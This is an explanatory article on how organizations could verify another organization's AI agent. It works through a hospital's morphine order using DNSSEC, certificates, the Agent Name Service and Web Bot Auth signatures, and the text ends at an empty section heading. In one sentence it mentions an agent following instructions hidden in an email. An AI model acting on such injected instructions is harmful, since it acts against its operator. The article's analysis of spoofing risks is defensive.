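# Agent registries and directories as trust anchors between organizations

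## What must a company know when another company's agent calls?

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as placing orders, on behalf of a person or an organization. An organization that receives a request from another organization's agent has to decide whether to accept it. Agent registries and directories, which list agents, could help with that decision because an entry can record which organization runs an agent and sometimes what that organization may do.

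A medicines wholesaler's ordering system might, for example, receive a message from an agent ordering two hundred ampoules of morphine for delivery the next day, with St Anne's Hospital listed as the buyer. The wholesaler may sell controlled drugs only to licensed buyers, but it has never dealt with St Anne's, and anyone with an internet connection could have written the message. In this example, the wholesaler is the receiving organization. The operator is the organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it, which should be the hospital. The operator need not be the company that built the underlying AI model or the one that rents out the server.

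Companies do not yet have a shared procedure for this check. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that they have no common way to prove who owns an agent or who answers for what it does. A volunteer group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes the web's formats, describes the same problem. W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* lists three things that nobody has an agreed way to verify before an interaction begins: the agent's identity, the entity that controls it and the scope of its authority. Some of those describing the problem also have a solution to offer (the project in Constantin's article belongs to Identity Digital, a firm that runs domain registries), but the wholesaler's position supports their complaint.

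### Five questions about one order

Before it ships any morphine, the wholesaler needs to know:

1. Which key signed the request? A key is a number that lets software sign a message, and a signature ties the order to that key.
2. Which name does the key belong to? A bare number means nothing to the wholesaler, but `st-annes.example` might.
3. Which legal entity operates the agent? Somebody registered that name, and it could be the hospital, a contractor or a thief with a credit card.
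4. What is that entity accredited for? St Anne's may be a real hospital and still have no licence to hold morphine.
5. Is all of this still true? The hospital may have lost its licence on Friday, or its key on Monday.

The answers come from different sources. The hospital's own computers hold the key, the domain name system holds the name, a company register lists the legal entity, and a medicines regulator issues the licence. Each of these can change without the others being updated. A "verified agent" badge is therefore of little use to the wholesaler until the wholesaler knows which of these facts were verified, and when.

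A registry can help with most of the list. Its operator can match a key to a name, look up the company, ask for the licence and remove entries that should no longer be trusted. But the registry can't show that a particular person authorized this order. The hospital's entry was made before the order and describes only the agent. If the chief pharmacist approved fifty ampoules and the agent asked for two hundred, the entry would look the same. To confirm that the pharmacist authorized the order, the wholesaler needs evidence tied to the transaction, such as the pharmacist's signed approval with the quantity in it.

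An entry also cannot show that the agent will behave well. An agent with an honest operator and a valid licence can still misread a stock sheet or follow instructions hidden in an email. At best, the wholesaler can use the entry to find out whom to call if something goes wrong, which is useful but does not make the order safe.

### Keys and signatures

Keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the three match. With keys of the usual size, nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on today's computers.

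RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in wide use, shows how this is possible. The hospital picks two prime numbers *p* and *q*. It publishes their product *n* = *pq* along with a number *e*, and keeps secret a number *d*, chosen so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To sign an order, the software first computes its hash, a number *h* that in practice changes if even one character of the order changes. The signature is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder when *h*^*d* is divided by *n*. The wholesaler computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and should get *h* back.

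A small example uses *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, so *n* = 33, with *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. An order with hash 4 gets the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The wholesaler cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33, and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody had altered the quantity in transit and the received order had a hash of 5, the two would not match. Real schemes pad the hash. They also use primes about three hundred digits long, because anyone who can factor *n* can work out *d*.

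A valid signature shows only which key signed a message. A thief can generate a new key pair in a second and use it to validly sign an order for morphine.

### Names, and the key at the top

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's shared database of names. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, point out that its records already hold cryptographic keys and email policies as well as network addresses. (They work at Verisign, which runs the .com registry and has an obvious interest in the DNS.)

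Domain names form a hierarchy that reads from right to left. The root is at the top, followed by top-level domains such as .com and then the names that organizations register. To look up `purchasing.st-annes.example`, a program called a resolver queries the root's servers to find the .example servers, queries those to find the servers for `st-annes.example`, and queries the hospital's own servers for the rest. The hospital can create names under its own domain without anyone's permission. If it publishes the agent's public key at `purchasing.st-annes.example`, the wholesaler can fetch that key and compare it with the one that signed the order.

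The original DNS had no signatures, so an attacker who could insert a false answer could substitute a false key. DNSSEC fixes this by having each level sign its own records and publish a signed fingerprint of each child's key. The wholesaler's resolver checks the hospital's key against the fingerprint published by .example, and the .example key against the fingerprint published by the root. The root has no parent, so its key comes with the resolver software.

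A trust anchor is a key or authority that the receiving organization accepts without further proof and bases its other checks on. DNSSEC has only one, as Arends (2026) notes in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, a briefing for network operators on behalf of ICANN, which coordinates the DNS and manages the root key.

ICANN has replaced that key only twice, most recently on 11 October 2026, and the timetable shows how awkward it is to change something that everybody trusts by default. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root's records on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves accept a new key only after they have seen it under the old key's signature for a while, and they were due to accept this one from 10 February. Twenty months later the new key took over signing, and a resolver that had only the old one could no longer validate the root.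 *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that ICANN declared the switch complete and on schedule four days afterward, while it looked into reports of affected systems. The old key is due to be revoked in January 2027.

Any agent registry that signs its entries must get its key into the wholesaler's system through a channel the wholesaler already trusts, and it needs a way to replace that key later.

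### Certificates

The web mostly relies on a different arrangement, with many trust anchors. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given public key belongs to a given name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CA keys, which serve as the trust anchors. The wholesaler would accept a certificate for `purchasing.st-annes.example` if a CA on its list had signed it and the certificate had not expired.

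For the most common type of certificate, the certificate authority (CA) uses domain validation, which checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to publish a particular record there. It does not verify the applicant's identity, so a fraudster who registers `st-annes-pharmacy.example` can get a genuine certificate for it.

The two arrangements can also work together. Under the DANE standard, a domain owner can put a fingerprint of its certificate in the DNS, where DNSSEC protects it. Seethiraju and colleagues suggest something similar for agents. Either way, the wholesaler gets only a name it can rely on. Proposals such as the Agent Name Service build agent identities on domain names, but facts about the legal entity and its licences have to come from bodies that know about companies and medicines.

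On the web, normally only the website presents a certificate, because the visitor needs to know they have reached the right site. When an agent places an order with a wholesaler, the wholesaler needs to know who is calling. It has to ask the agent to prove control of a key, either while the connection is being set up or by signing each request.

### Four kinds of list

People in this field use "registry", "directory" and "index" almost interchangeably, but the ideas differ in whether anyone has checked the agents listed, which matters to the wholesaler. A registry, strictly, is a record whose keeper checks something about each agent before entering it. A directory is a searchable list of agents and their details, which its keeper may or may not have checked. An index is a list that a program compiles from what others have published, much as a search engine does, so an agent's presence in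 it shows only that the program found the entry. A naming service gives each agent a unique name and turns that name into an address, a key or some other record.

One system can do several of these jobs. The DNS is a naming service, and every top-level domain in it has a registry, though often the registry's operator mainly checks that nobody else already has the name. The wholesaler therefore has to find out what a system's operator checked, because what the system is called won't tell it much.

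### Finding an agent and checking a caller

Suppose the hospital had started the exchange by sending its agent to find a supplier with morphine in stock. The agent would need a list of wholesalers, their addresses and the protocols they accept. This task is called discovery, and a large share of proposals for agent registries and directories serve it.

One example is the *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), which is meant to let AI models find agents and tools as they need them, the way search engines find web pages. The project's introduction, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, reduces discovery to one question, which resource can help with the task at hand. The wholesaler doesn't face that question, because the agent has already contacted it.

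Seethiraju and colleagues also study discovery. They list what a client must learn about an agent before calling it: where it is, what it can do, which protocol it uses, and whether the description and the connection are authentic. They then test whether all of this fits into one DNS reply. Since there is little data on live agents, they used 119,757 published service addresses as stand-ins, together with the tool names in 13,607 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to AI models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol). They estimate that the reply would take 1,026 bytes, under the 1,232-byte maximum that engineers recommend. About 300 of those bytes go to the DNSSEC signature and 35 to the certificate fingerprint. The result is useful for anyone building discovery, but the wholesaler would learn little from such a record, because it has a place for the agent's abilities but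 not for its operator's legal name or licence.

A directory of agents to call can also help verify callers. If the hospital publishes a key so that others can call its agent safely, the wholesaler can use the same key to verify the agent's outgoing orders. But a purchasing agent that only makes calls has no particular reason to be listed. It may have no public address, and the hospital may prefer not to advertise which software buys its opioids. The directory could therefore omit the agents that the wholesaler needs to check.

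*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a group developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. Such authentication could help a wholesaler check a calling agent's key and who is presenting it, but not whether the caller is licensed to buy morphine. Flanagan also observes that standards groups with "AI" in their descriptions often work on different problems and duplicate each other less than one might expect.

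### How DAWN left trust out

Web Bot Auth belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's core protocols. In October 2026 the IETF approved the charter of another working group, DAWN, which explicitly separates discovery from trust. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits the group to how a client requests and receives the minimum public information about an AI resource, such as its type, how to reach it, its protocol and the services it offers. The charter excludes identity management for agents, indexing and search across the wider internet, and methods for managing or evaluating trust, apart from secure exchange between the participants.

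DAWN could give the wholesaler a standard way to look up the hospital's agents and verify that nobody tampered with the answer, but it won't show who is responsible for those agents or what they are authorized to buy.

The plan started out much bigger. In April, *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026) criticized discovery's dependence on proprietary directories or manual configuration. By June the proposal had become a formal meeting request, *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (Farrel, 2026), which called for any "entity", from a computing task to an AI agent, to be able to learn what others are, what they offer and "whether they can be trusted". The request also described a governance system for registering entities as integral to the effort. Such a system would have come fairly close to what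 the wholesaler needs.

Most of the argument at the Vienna meeting on 21 July was about scope. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group would not try to "boil the ocean". Jonathan Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable but thought discovery inside a single organization was manageable. Eric Rescorla said the two were totally different problems and the internet-wide one was not plausible. Jari Arkko proposed keeping one scenario, in which a client discovers something from a party it already knows and trusts.

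Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that leaving trust out made little sense, because some of the agents a client finds at internet scale might be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before discovery. Rescorla did not want a bigger scope, but wrote in the meeting's chat that the plan was to solve an easy problem and to "have no plan to solve anything difficult".

Sardar's point is a good one, and after a few more rounds of revision the charter addressed it by dropping the internet-wide search that made it matter. The August draft covered discovery "between organizations". Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, temporarily blocked it and asked how that differed from the internet as a whole. In comments that the IETF keeps with the charter's voting record, Danyliw also asked whether a promise merely to "consider" protecting the information meant that the group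 could ignore the matter. The approved text commits the group to protecting the integrity of discovery information and narrows "between organizations" to cooperating parties that have trust relationships and communicate over the public internet.

Charles Eckel, another member of the steering group, welcomed the exclusions because they leave identity and authorization to other efforts. Eckel pointed to WIMSE, an IETF group on identity for software workloads, which was then adopting a draft on identity and authorization for agents. That draft relies on OAuth, the standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account, to establish who delegated what to whom. The exclusions may not last, since the charter allows a later version or another group to take up the excluded tasks.

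Limiting the scope this way looks like a sound engineering decision, since standards groups struggle when they try to do everything. But it doesn't solve the wholesaler's hardest case, which is a new customer. A hospital that has bought from the wholesaler for ten years fits the charter well, and the two could have exchanged public keys along with the supply contract. St Anne's is ordering for the first time, so the wholesaler has yet to establish the trust relationship that DAWN takes as its starting point.

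## How does a domain-based naming service vouch for an agent?

St Anne's has no history with the wholesaler, but it has a domain name. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each version of an agent a name inside its operator's domain, has an outside party check that the operator controls the domain, and records the result in a public log that the wholesaler can consult.

### From a new directory to the old DNS

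The project began with *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a paper by Vineeth Sai Narajala, Ken Huang and two colleagues that proposed a universal directory of agents whose names only resembled domain names. In the version they filed with the IETF in May 2025, they called the DNS insufficient for this purpose.

By April 2026 they had more or less reversed that judgement. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cut the agent's name from six parts to three and built it around a real domain name. It also added two certificates and a transparency log (a public record that reveals later changes or deletions), and left searching for agents to independent services. The lead author, Scott Courtney, works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The text was an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF and was due to expire on 15 October.

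By then the project was moving elsewhere. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS, and did so on 10 November. The specification now has seven documents, numbered ANS-0 to ANS-6. In its launch announcement, the Linux Foundation describes the specification as formalized. The project's own website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the documents "drafts under active development", which seems nearer the truth. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), every one of them still had a version number of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 on 19 November, and a GoDaddy employee's proposal to relabel them "Active" was waiting for approval. (AI agents wrote that article, as a summary of one in the trade outlet ActuIA, and the site published it without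 a human reading it first. Its finer details need some caution.)

The April draft sets out the mechanics step by step. The November text keeps the outline but makes several of the parts optional.

### Registering the hospital's agent

The purchasing agent's name would be `ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.st-annes.example`. It consists of a fixed prefix, a version number and an ordinary host name, which the hospital can create under its own domain. To register it, the hospital deals with a registration authority, which Courtney and colleagues compare to a notary. Under the April draft, the process goes like this:

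1. The hospital's software generates a key pair and sends the registration authority the host name, the version, a display name and at least one address where other software can reach the agent. It also sends a certificate signing request, which contains the public key. The private key never leaves the hospital.
2. The registration authority checks that the hospital controls the host name. It uses ACME, the protocol by which websites get certificates automatically. The authority issues a random token, and the hospital publishes a value derived from it, either in the DNS at `_acme-challenge.purchasing.st-annes.example` or in a file on the web server at that host name.
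3. The registration authority obtains two certificates. A public CA, of the kind browsers trust, issues a server certificate for the host name (the hospital can also bring one it already has). A private CA issues an identity certificate for the full ANS name, version included.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to the transparency log. After this nobody can edit the registration, only add to its history.
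5. The hospital receives the certificates, along with the text of several DNS records, and publishes the records itself.

The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on standards for public certificates, doesn't allow server certificates to contain names in web-address form, such as `ans://` names. The agent therefore needs a second certificate, the identity certificate, which no public CA can issue. Each new version of the agent's software gets its own identity certificate, while the server certificate stays the same.

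In the April draft, the DNS records in step 5 include one at `_ans` that gives the agent's protocol and the location of its agent card, the file in which an agent describes itself. Another, at `_ans-badge`, holds the web address of the agent's log entry, and two more can hold fingerprints of the certificates. The November design replaces some of these records. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that the main records now use the format of a separate project, DNS-AID, and that ANS adds one record pointing to the log.

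The newer text also asks for less. By Le Fil IA's account, the host name is the only mandatory proof of identity, and the identity certificate and the fingerprint records are optional. DNSSEC isn't required either. (It wasn't in April: the registration authority would warn a hospital with an unsigned domain and register the agent anyway.)

After these steps, the registration authority knows that the applicant controls `purchasing.st-annes.example`, but not that St Anne's is a hospital. Courtney and colleagues open their draft with a payment agent fooled by a look-alike domain that has a valid certificate. They blame domain validation, yet it is the only identity check their own registration process requires. A fraudster who owned `st-annes-pharmacy.example` could complete all five steps. The draft has an optional field for a legal entity identifier, a standard code for organizations, but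 Le Fil IA lists that part of the new specification as postponed.

ANS therefore helps most if the wholesaler already knows from another source which domain belongs to the hospital. The wholesaler could find the domain on the hospital's licence, if the medicines regulator printed it there, or confirm it by phoning the hospital on a number it had looked up independently.

Registration also has drawbacks for the hospital. A purchasing agent that only places orders doesn't need a public address, but the April draft requires one. The log is also public, so anyone could see that the agent exists and when the hospital updated it. Courtney and colleagues allow other arrangements, including an "extranet" version shared by a group of partner organizations. A few hundred hospitals and their wholesalers could run one, hide the log from outsiders, and choose their own private CA. That might suit controlled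 drugs better than the public service, although someone would have to decide which hospitals to let in.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Suppose the call goes the other way, and the wholesaler's software tries to connect to the hospital's agent. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, each adding a step to the one below.

At Bronze, the client checks the server certificate against its list of public CAs, as a browser does. Silver adds DANE, the standard for publishing a certificate's fingerprint in the DNS. Gold adds a check of a mathematical proof that the registration is in the transparency log.

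The levels describe what a client has checked, not the agent itself. Two companies can connect to the same agent and reach different levels if one skips a step, so a supplier that advertised a "Gold agent" would be misusing the term.

DANE needs a closer look, because several designs lean on it. The hospital's record would look like this:

`_443._tcp.purchasing.st-annes.example TLSA 3 0 1 <hash>`

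The 3 means that the client should accept this exact certificate, the 0 means that the hash covers the whole certificate, and the 1 means that the hash function is SHA-256. If a careless CA gave a thief a certificate for the hospital's host name, Bronze would accept it, but Silver would reject it because its hash is different.

Because the hash covers the whole certificate, the hospital has to replace the DNS record at every renewal. A renewed certificate has new dates and a new serial number, so its hash changes even if the key stays the same. Courtney and colleagues list the effect of a renewal on the DNS as "None". That looks like a mistake, and a hospital that left its record unchanged would fail the Silver check after its first renewal.

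The larger problem is that DANE works only with DNSSEC. Under the standard, clients ignore any fingerprint whose signatures they can't validate. They then fall back to the ordinary certificate check, which is Bronze. Since the draft defines Gold as all three steps, an agent in an unsigned domain can't reach it, however good its log entry is.

That rules out most domains. In 2024, fewer than one in ten .com names had DNSSEC signatures, and roughly a third of internet users relied on resolvers that checked them. The second figure matters less here because the wholesaler can turn on checking in its own resolver, but the wholesaler can't sign the hospital's domain. The low rate of signing probably explains why the ANS project doesn't require DNSSEC. As a result, many registered agents will never have a usable fingerprint in the DNS.

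Courtney and colleagues say that the three steps use different trust channels (the CA system, the DNS and the log). The channels do use different keys, so DANE can catch a CA's error, and if somebody tampers with the log, its proofs no longer verify. But all three depend on control of the domain. A thief who got the password to the hospital's DNS account could pass the ACME check, obtain both certificates, publish matching fingerprints, and register an agent that passed at Gold. The log would record the thief's registration, and the hospital could notice it there if somebody was watching for new entries.

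### When the agent calls

In the wholesaler's case, the hospital's agent makes the connection, so the wholesaler needs a certificate from that agent. ANS handles this with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and in its mutual form both sides present certificates.

The agent contacts the wholesaler's ordering system, which sends its own server certificate and requests the agent's. The agent sends its identity certificate and signs a digest of the conversation so far with the matching private key. Since every conversation is different, a thief who recorded an old connection couldn't reuse the signature. The wholesaler's system checks the signature and confirms that the ANS private CA issued the certificate. If both checks pass, the encrypted connection opens, and the wholesaler knows that the caller holds the key for `ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.st-annes.example`.

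The handshake in the April draft has one more step, in which the caller looks up the other side in the log, but it has no matching step for the side that receives the call. The wholesaler could add one. Its software would read the name from the identity certificate, find the `_ans-badge` record under that host name, fetch the log entry, and compare the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the entry. It would also check whether the registration was still active. A developer who implemented only the listed steps would leave out these checks, even though the wholesaler is the one that could lose the morphine.

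The November text deals with this better. According to Le Fil IA, an agent must check three things about its peer, all tied to a single certificate: the log contains the certificate for that agent, the registration is valid and unrevoked, and the peer holds the private key. The peer can prove it holds the key through mutual TLS or through DPoP, a standard in which the caller signs a short statement containing the method and address of each web request. The wholesaler can make the log checks online, or offline with a signed receipt and a short-lived status token.

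Neither method of proof leaves the wholesaler with a signed order. Mutual TLS protects the order in transit, but once the connection closes, the wholesaler has only its own records to show an inspector. A DPoP statement covers the web address the order was sent to, but not the order's contents, in this case two hundred ampoules. Courtney and colleagues recognize the limitation of mutual TLS and recommend separate digital signatures for anything that others will have to verify later. They also keep human authorization out of the handshake, so any evidence that the chief pharmacist approved the purchase travels in a separate token, which the wholesaler has to request and check for itself. Le Fil IA reports that the current revision excludes delegation altogether.

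### Whose key does the wholesaler have to trust?

The wholesaler's system accepted the identity certificate because the private CA had signed it. To check that signature, the system needed the private CA's root certificate, which contains the CA's public key. Browsers and operating systems don't include this root certificate, so someone at the wholesaler has to install it. From then on, the private CA can vouch for any agent under any domain name.

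The trust anchor in this design is the private CA's root certificate. DNS supplies the name, but the wholesaler believes the caller's claim to that name because the private CA has certified it.

Courtney and colleagues write that a company checking an agent "needs no relationship with the RA" (registration authority). That is true commercially, since the wholesaler signs no contract and pays no fee. But under the draft, the ANS software kit installs the root certificate automatically. A developer who added the kit to the ordering system would be adding a trust anchor, possibly without anyone responsible for controlled drugs having considered who runs that CA or how carefully. The registration authority's operator may also run the CA. The CA/Browser Forum's rules limit how long public certificates can last, but that limit doesn't apply to the private CA's certificates.

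Under the plan, many registration authorities would operate side by side, and the software would download a bundle of root certificates, one for each authority that met the rules. This would reduce dependence on any single company but bring back a weakness of the web's certificates. Unless the rules limited each authority to certain names, even the least careful one could issue a certificate for the hospital's agent. Courtney and colleagues leave federation to future work, along with a paper on who should look after the root.

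The November text makes the identity certificate optional, which changes the trust anchor. If the hospital's agent has only an ordinary server certificate, no private CA is involved, and the log entry connects the agent to its registration. The wholesaler then depends on the log's signing key and needs to know which logs to trust.

This is easy to get wrong because the address of the log comes from the caller's own DNS records. A fraudster could set up a server that imitates a log, fill it with entries, and point to it from their own domain. docs.rs' *ans-verify 0.1.3* documents a code library that performs these checks. If a developer lists the log servers to trust, the library rejects all others before making any request. Otherwise, it fetches an entry from any server that the DNS record names. A wholesaler using the library should set the list first.

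### A version number is only a declaration

ANS requires a new registration, and a new version number in the agent's ANS name, after every change to the agent's software or capabilities. Nobody can reuse a version number. This rule addresses the risk that a supplier will quietly replace the AI model inside an agent that has passed a security audit. The agent's certificate would stay valid and its address would stay the same, but the audit would no longer apply to the software that was running.

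Even after a one-line fix, the hospital has to register the agent again. It must create a new key, prove control of the domain again, install a new certificate and update its DNS records, although the software kit reduces this to one command. Courtney and colleagues want a registration authority to handle at least 1,000 registrations an hour. At that rate, one authority working around the clock could keep up with 168,000 agents that each changed once a week.

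However, nothing forces the hospital to register a change. The registration authority never sees the agent's code. It can store a hash of the agent's description of itself, and a monitoring service can compare the published description and DNS records with the log. But if the hospital installs a new model without changing the description, every check still passes. If the hospital rents the model from a company that updates it without notice, the hospital may not know that the model has changed.

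Courtney and colleagues write in their introduction that the mechanisms prove "which version was declared and when". To go further, they suggest two techniques for future work: trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that can sign a measurement of the software loaded into them) and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Even a trusted execution environment at the hospital would measure only the hospital's own software, not a model running in somebody else's data center.

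Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, goes further in *AI agents still have a trust problem*, writing that ANS lets any business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version and whether its ownership or software has changed. The April draft doesn't support the claims about software and only partly supports the one about ownership.

In Sine's example, a supplier buys the procurement agent that a customer relies on, keeps the software and domain name the same, and nudges the agent into recommending the supplier's products. ANS checks for a change of control in three ways: it repeats the domain check at each renewal or new version, monitors the public record of who registered the domain, and looks for a second operator registering an agent at the same host name. None of these checks would detect a supplier that bought the whole company behind the agent,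 because the same company would still hold the domain. The nudge would require a new version number, but ANS would rely on the supplier to report it.

The wholesaler still benefits from recording an agent's version number. If version 1.4.2 of a hospital's agent starts ordering ten times too much morphine, the wholesaler can tell the hospital which version the agent declared and when the hospital registered it. If the declaration was false, the wholesaler can also hold the hospital accountable for that.

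### Designs that need no registration authority

DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery) comes from engineers at Infoblox, a seller of DNS management software, and elsewhere. It uses no registration authority. As Seethiraju and colleagues describe it, an operator gives its agent a domain name that includes what the agent can do, then publishes a service binding record (a DNS record type that says how to connect to a service) with the agent's address and pointers to further details. The design requires DNSSEC and uses a DANE fingerprint to protect the connection.

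Only the owner of the domain vouches for the agent here, and the DNSSEC chain shows that the records are the owner's. The wholesaler therefore needs no trust anchor beyond the root key its resolver already holds. But it gets no independent record of when the hospital registered or changed an agent, and the hospital has to sign its domain, which few do.

Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* reports that the two companies present their projects as complementary. According to Courtney and colleagues, clients can use DNS-AID to find where to connect and ANS to decide whether to trust the agent. The description of DNS-AID is fair, but the description of ANS overstates what it does, since it mainly checks control of a domain. The two projects are converging, now that ANS has adopted DNS-AID's record format and the Linux Foundation hosts both.

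Seethiraju and colleagues, the Verisign engineers who fitted an agent's details into a single DNS reply, object that ANS and DNS-AID both need too many lookups. With ANS, a client looks up the host name, the fingerprint and several other records, then contacts a registry. With DNS-AID, it fetches the service record and the fingerprint, and may also have to consult outside registries. Each extra request adds delay and can fail. They would put everything into one new record under the agent's name, signed with DNSSEC and containing the certificate's fingerprint.

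Their estimate of 1,026 bytes assumes an older, bulkier signature type. With the newer type that many domains are adopting, the same reply would take about 830 bytes. The 1,232-byte limit would then leave room for nearly 900 characters of tool names. The top one percent of the servers they studied had more than 1,900, so those replies would have to travel over a slower kind of connection. The engineers measured only size and have not yet compared the speed of the three designs, so the case for a single record is plausible but incomplete.

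Verisign's record would be about as strong as DNS-AID's as evidence about a caller, because the domain's owner writes it and DNSSEC protects it. In both designs, the fingerprint is meant to authenticate an agent that others connect to. If the hospital's agent used the same certificate and key when placing an order, the wholesaler could compare fingerprints and conclude that the caller belonged to `st-annes.example`. But this would require an agreement about how callers present themselves, which ANS has and a discovery record alone doesn't provide.

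If a hospital and a wholesaler both had domains signed with DNSSEC, they could get most of what ANS offers for this one order without a registration authority. The hospital would publish the agent's key in its DNS, and the agent would sign the order. The advantages of using ANS are a log with a history, a common procedure for callers, and a way to include the many domains without DNSSEC. However, the wholesaler would have to trust the registration authority, which it would not need to do with DNSSEC alone.

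### Who uses ANS, and who gains from it

Eleven organizations support the project. 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026) names nine of them: Cloudflare, DigiCert, GoDaddy, Salesforce, Infoblox, Radix, DistributedApps.ai, HOL and Cisco's Outshift. An organization can support a standard without registering or checking any agents.

There is less evidence of use. The Linux Foundation gives two examples. The agent directory of AGNTCY, another of its projects, can now verify ANS identities. ANS Finder, a search tool, follows the Agentic Resource Discovery specification and passes its tests. These examples show that other software can work with ANS, but not that any company has accepted an order from a stranger's agent because of an ANS check.

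GoDaddy has gone furthest, with a product called Agent Identity that it describes as its implementation of ANS. Anyone can search the product's registry, and operators can publish their own agents in it. There seems to be no public count of how many have done so. Outside interest in the code was slight at first. In mid-June, ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded two stars and two copies by other developers. The code had then been public under GoDaddy's account for less than six weeks, so these figures are little guide to interest in December.

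Sine argues for ANS by analogy with the DNS, which gave websites stable names that no single company controlled. Businesses built their reputations on those names. Sine expects that without an equivalent for agents, each large platform will identify its agents in its own way, and those agents will work best with the platform's preferred merchants and payment services. The newsletter Open Source Watch adds that the DNS handles more than 100 million queries a second and that its failures, though bad, are rare.

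The argument about platforms is the strongest of these. A hospital that changes its cloud provider keeps its domain name, so it can also keep an identity built on that domain. The wholesaler would also have one procedure for all its customers, whichever company's AI they used.

But the companies making the case have a commercial interest in it. GoDaddy earns money from domain names and certificates, and every agent with an ANS identity needs a name and at least one certificate. DigiCert is a CA, and Radix, Verisign and Identity Digital run top-level domains. Identity Digital also has its own DNS-based identity project, DNSid. Rudra reports that GoDaddy's staff hold three of the five seats on the committee that steers ANS. An election is due within a year, after which no company may hold half the seats or more.

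This doesn't make the design wrong, and the companies that run the DNS are the obvious ones to extend it. But it does give them a reason to describe proof of domain control as something more. When the plan became public in June, the promise was that a company could look up an agent and see who operated it, what it had clearance to do and whether its code had changed, according to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*. In November, Sine was still writing that ANS would confirm what agents "are authorized to do". The project's website claims less and leaves each application to decide what a peer may do, so the wholesaler would have to check for the morphine licence somewhere else.

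## How do lists of approved agents work?

ANS relies on a registration authority to vouch for each agent. Web Bot Auth, which the IETF group of the same name is standardizing, has no such authority. Each operator publishes its agent's public keys on its own website, and the agent signs its requests. Receiving organizations keep lists of the operators they accept, or use someone else's list. The signature ties a request to a web address, and the list keeper judges whether the organization behind that address is acceptable.

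*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, and Major works at Google. The working group has adopted their text, but it is still a draft.

Lists of approved agents are meant to replace some weak ways of recognizing bots. Most bots send a name in the User-Agent header, which anyone can copy. Many operators also publish the network addresses their bots use, but they often rent those addresses from a cloud provider, so little connects an address to the company using it. A secret shared with each website would be harder to fake, but a bot that visits thousands of sites can't arrange one with each.

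### Signing one order

Suppose the agent at St Anne's sends its morphine order as a web request. With the long values cut, the request would start like this:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.wholesaler.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the order>:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://purchasing.st-annes.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
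  created=1796378400;expires=1796378460;
  keyid="<hash of the public key>";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:<signature>:
```

The `Signature-Agent` header gives the web address where the hospital publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers: the method (POST, which sends data), the wholesaler's host name, the path, the hash of the order and the `Signature-Agent` entry. It then gives the times the signature was created and expires, here a minute apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The `keyid` is a hash of the public key, and the tag marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature. The agent's software writes all of these as lines of text, which it signs with the private key.

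The wholesaler's software takes the address from `Signature-Agent`, adds `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and fetches the file there over HTTPS. This file is the hospital's key directory, a short list of public keys. The software picks the key whose hash matches `keyid`, rebuilds the lines of text from the request it received, and checks the signature against them. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired and that the order matches its hash.

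The wholesaler's software must not follow a redirect when it fetches the directory. It must also look up each key together with its web address, never by `keyid` alone. If it used only the `keyid`, a fraudster whose key the wholesaler had already stored could sign an order, put the hospital's address in the header, and have the order attributed to the hospital. The hospital couldn't detect this, because the wholesaler's software would never contact its directory.

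The wholesaler can store a copy of the directory and refresh it when it expires, instead of fetching it for every order. If the directory is unreachable and there is no stored copy, Meunier and Major want the software to record the request as "unverified", separately from requests with a bad signature, because the hospital's website may be down.

### How much does the signature cover?

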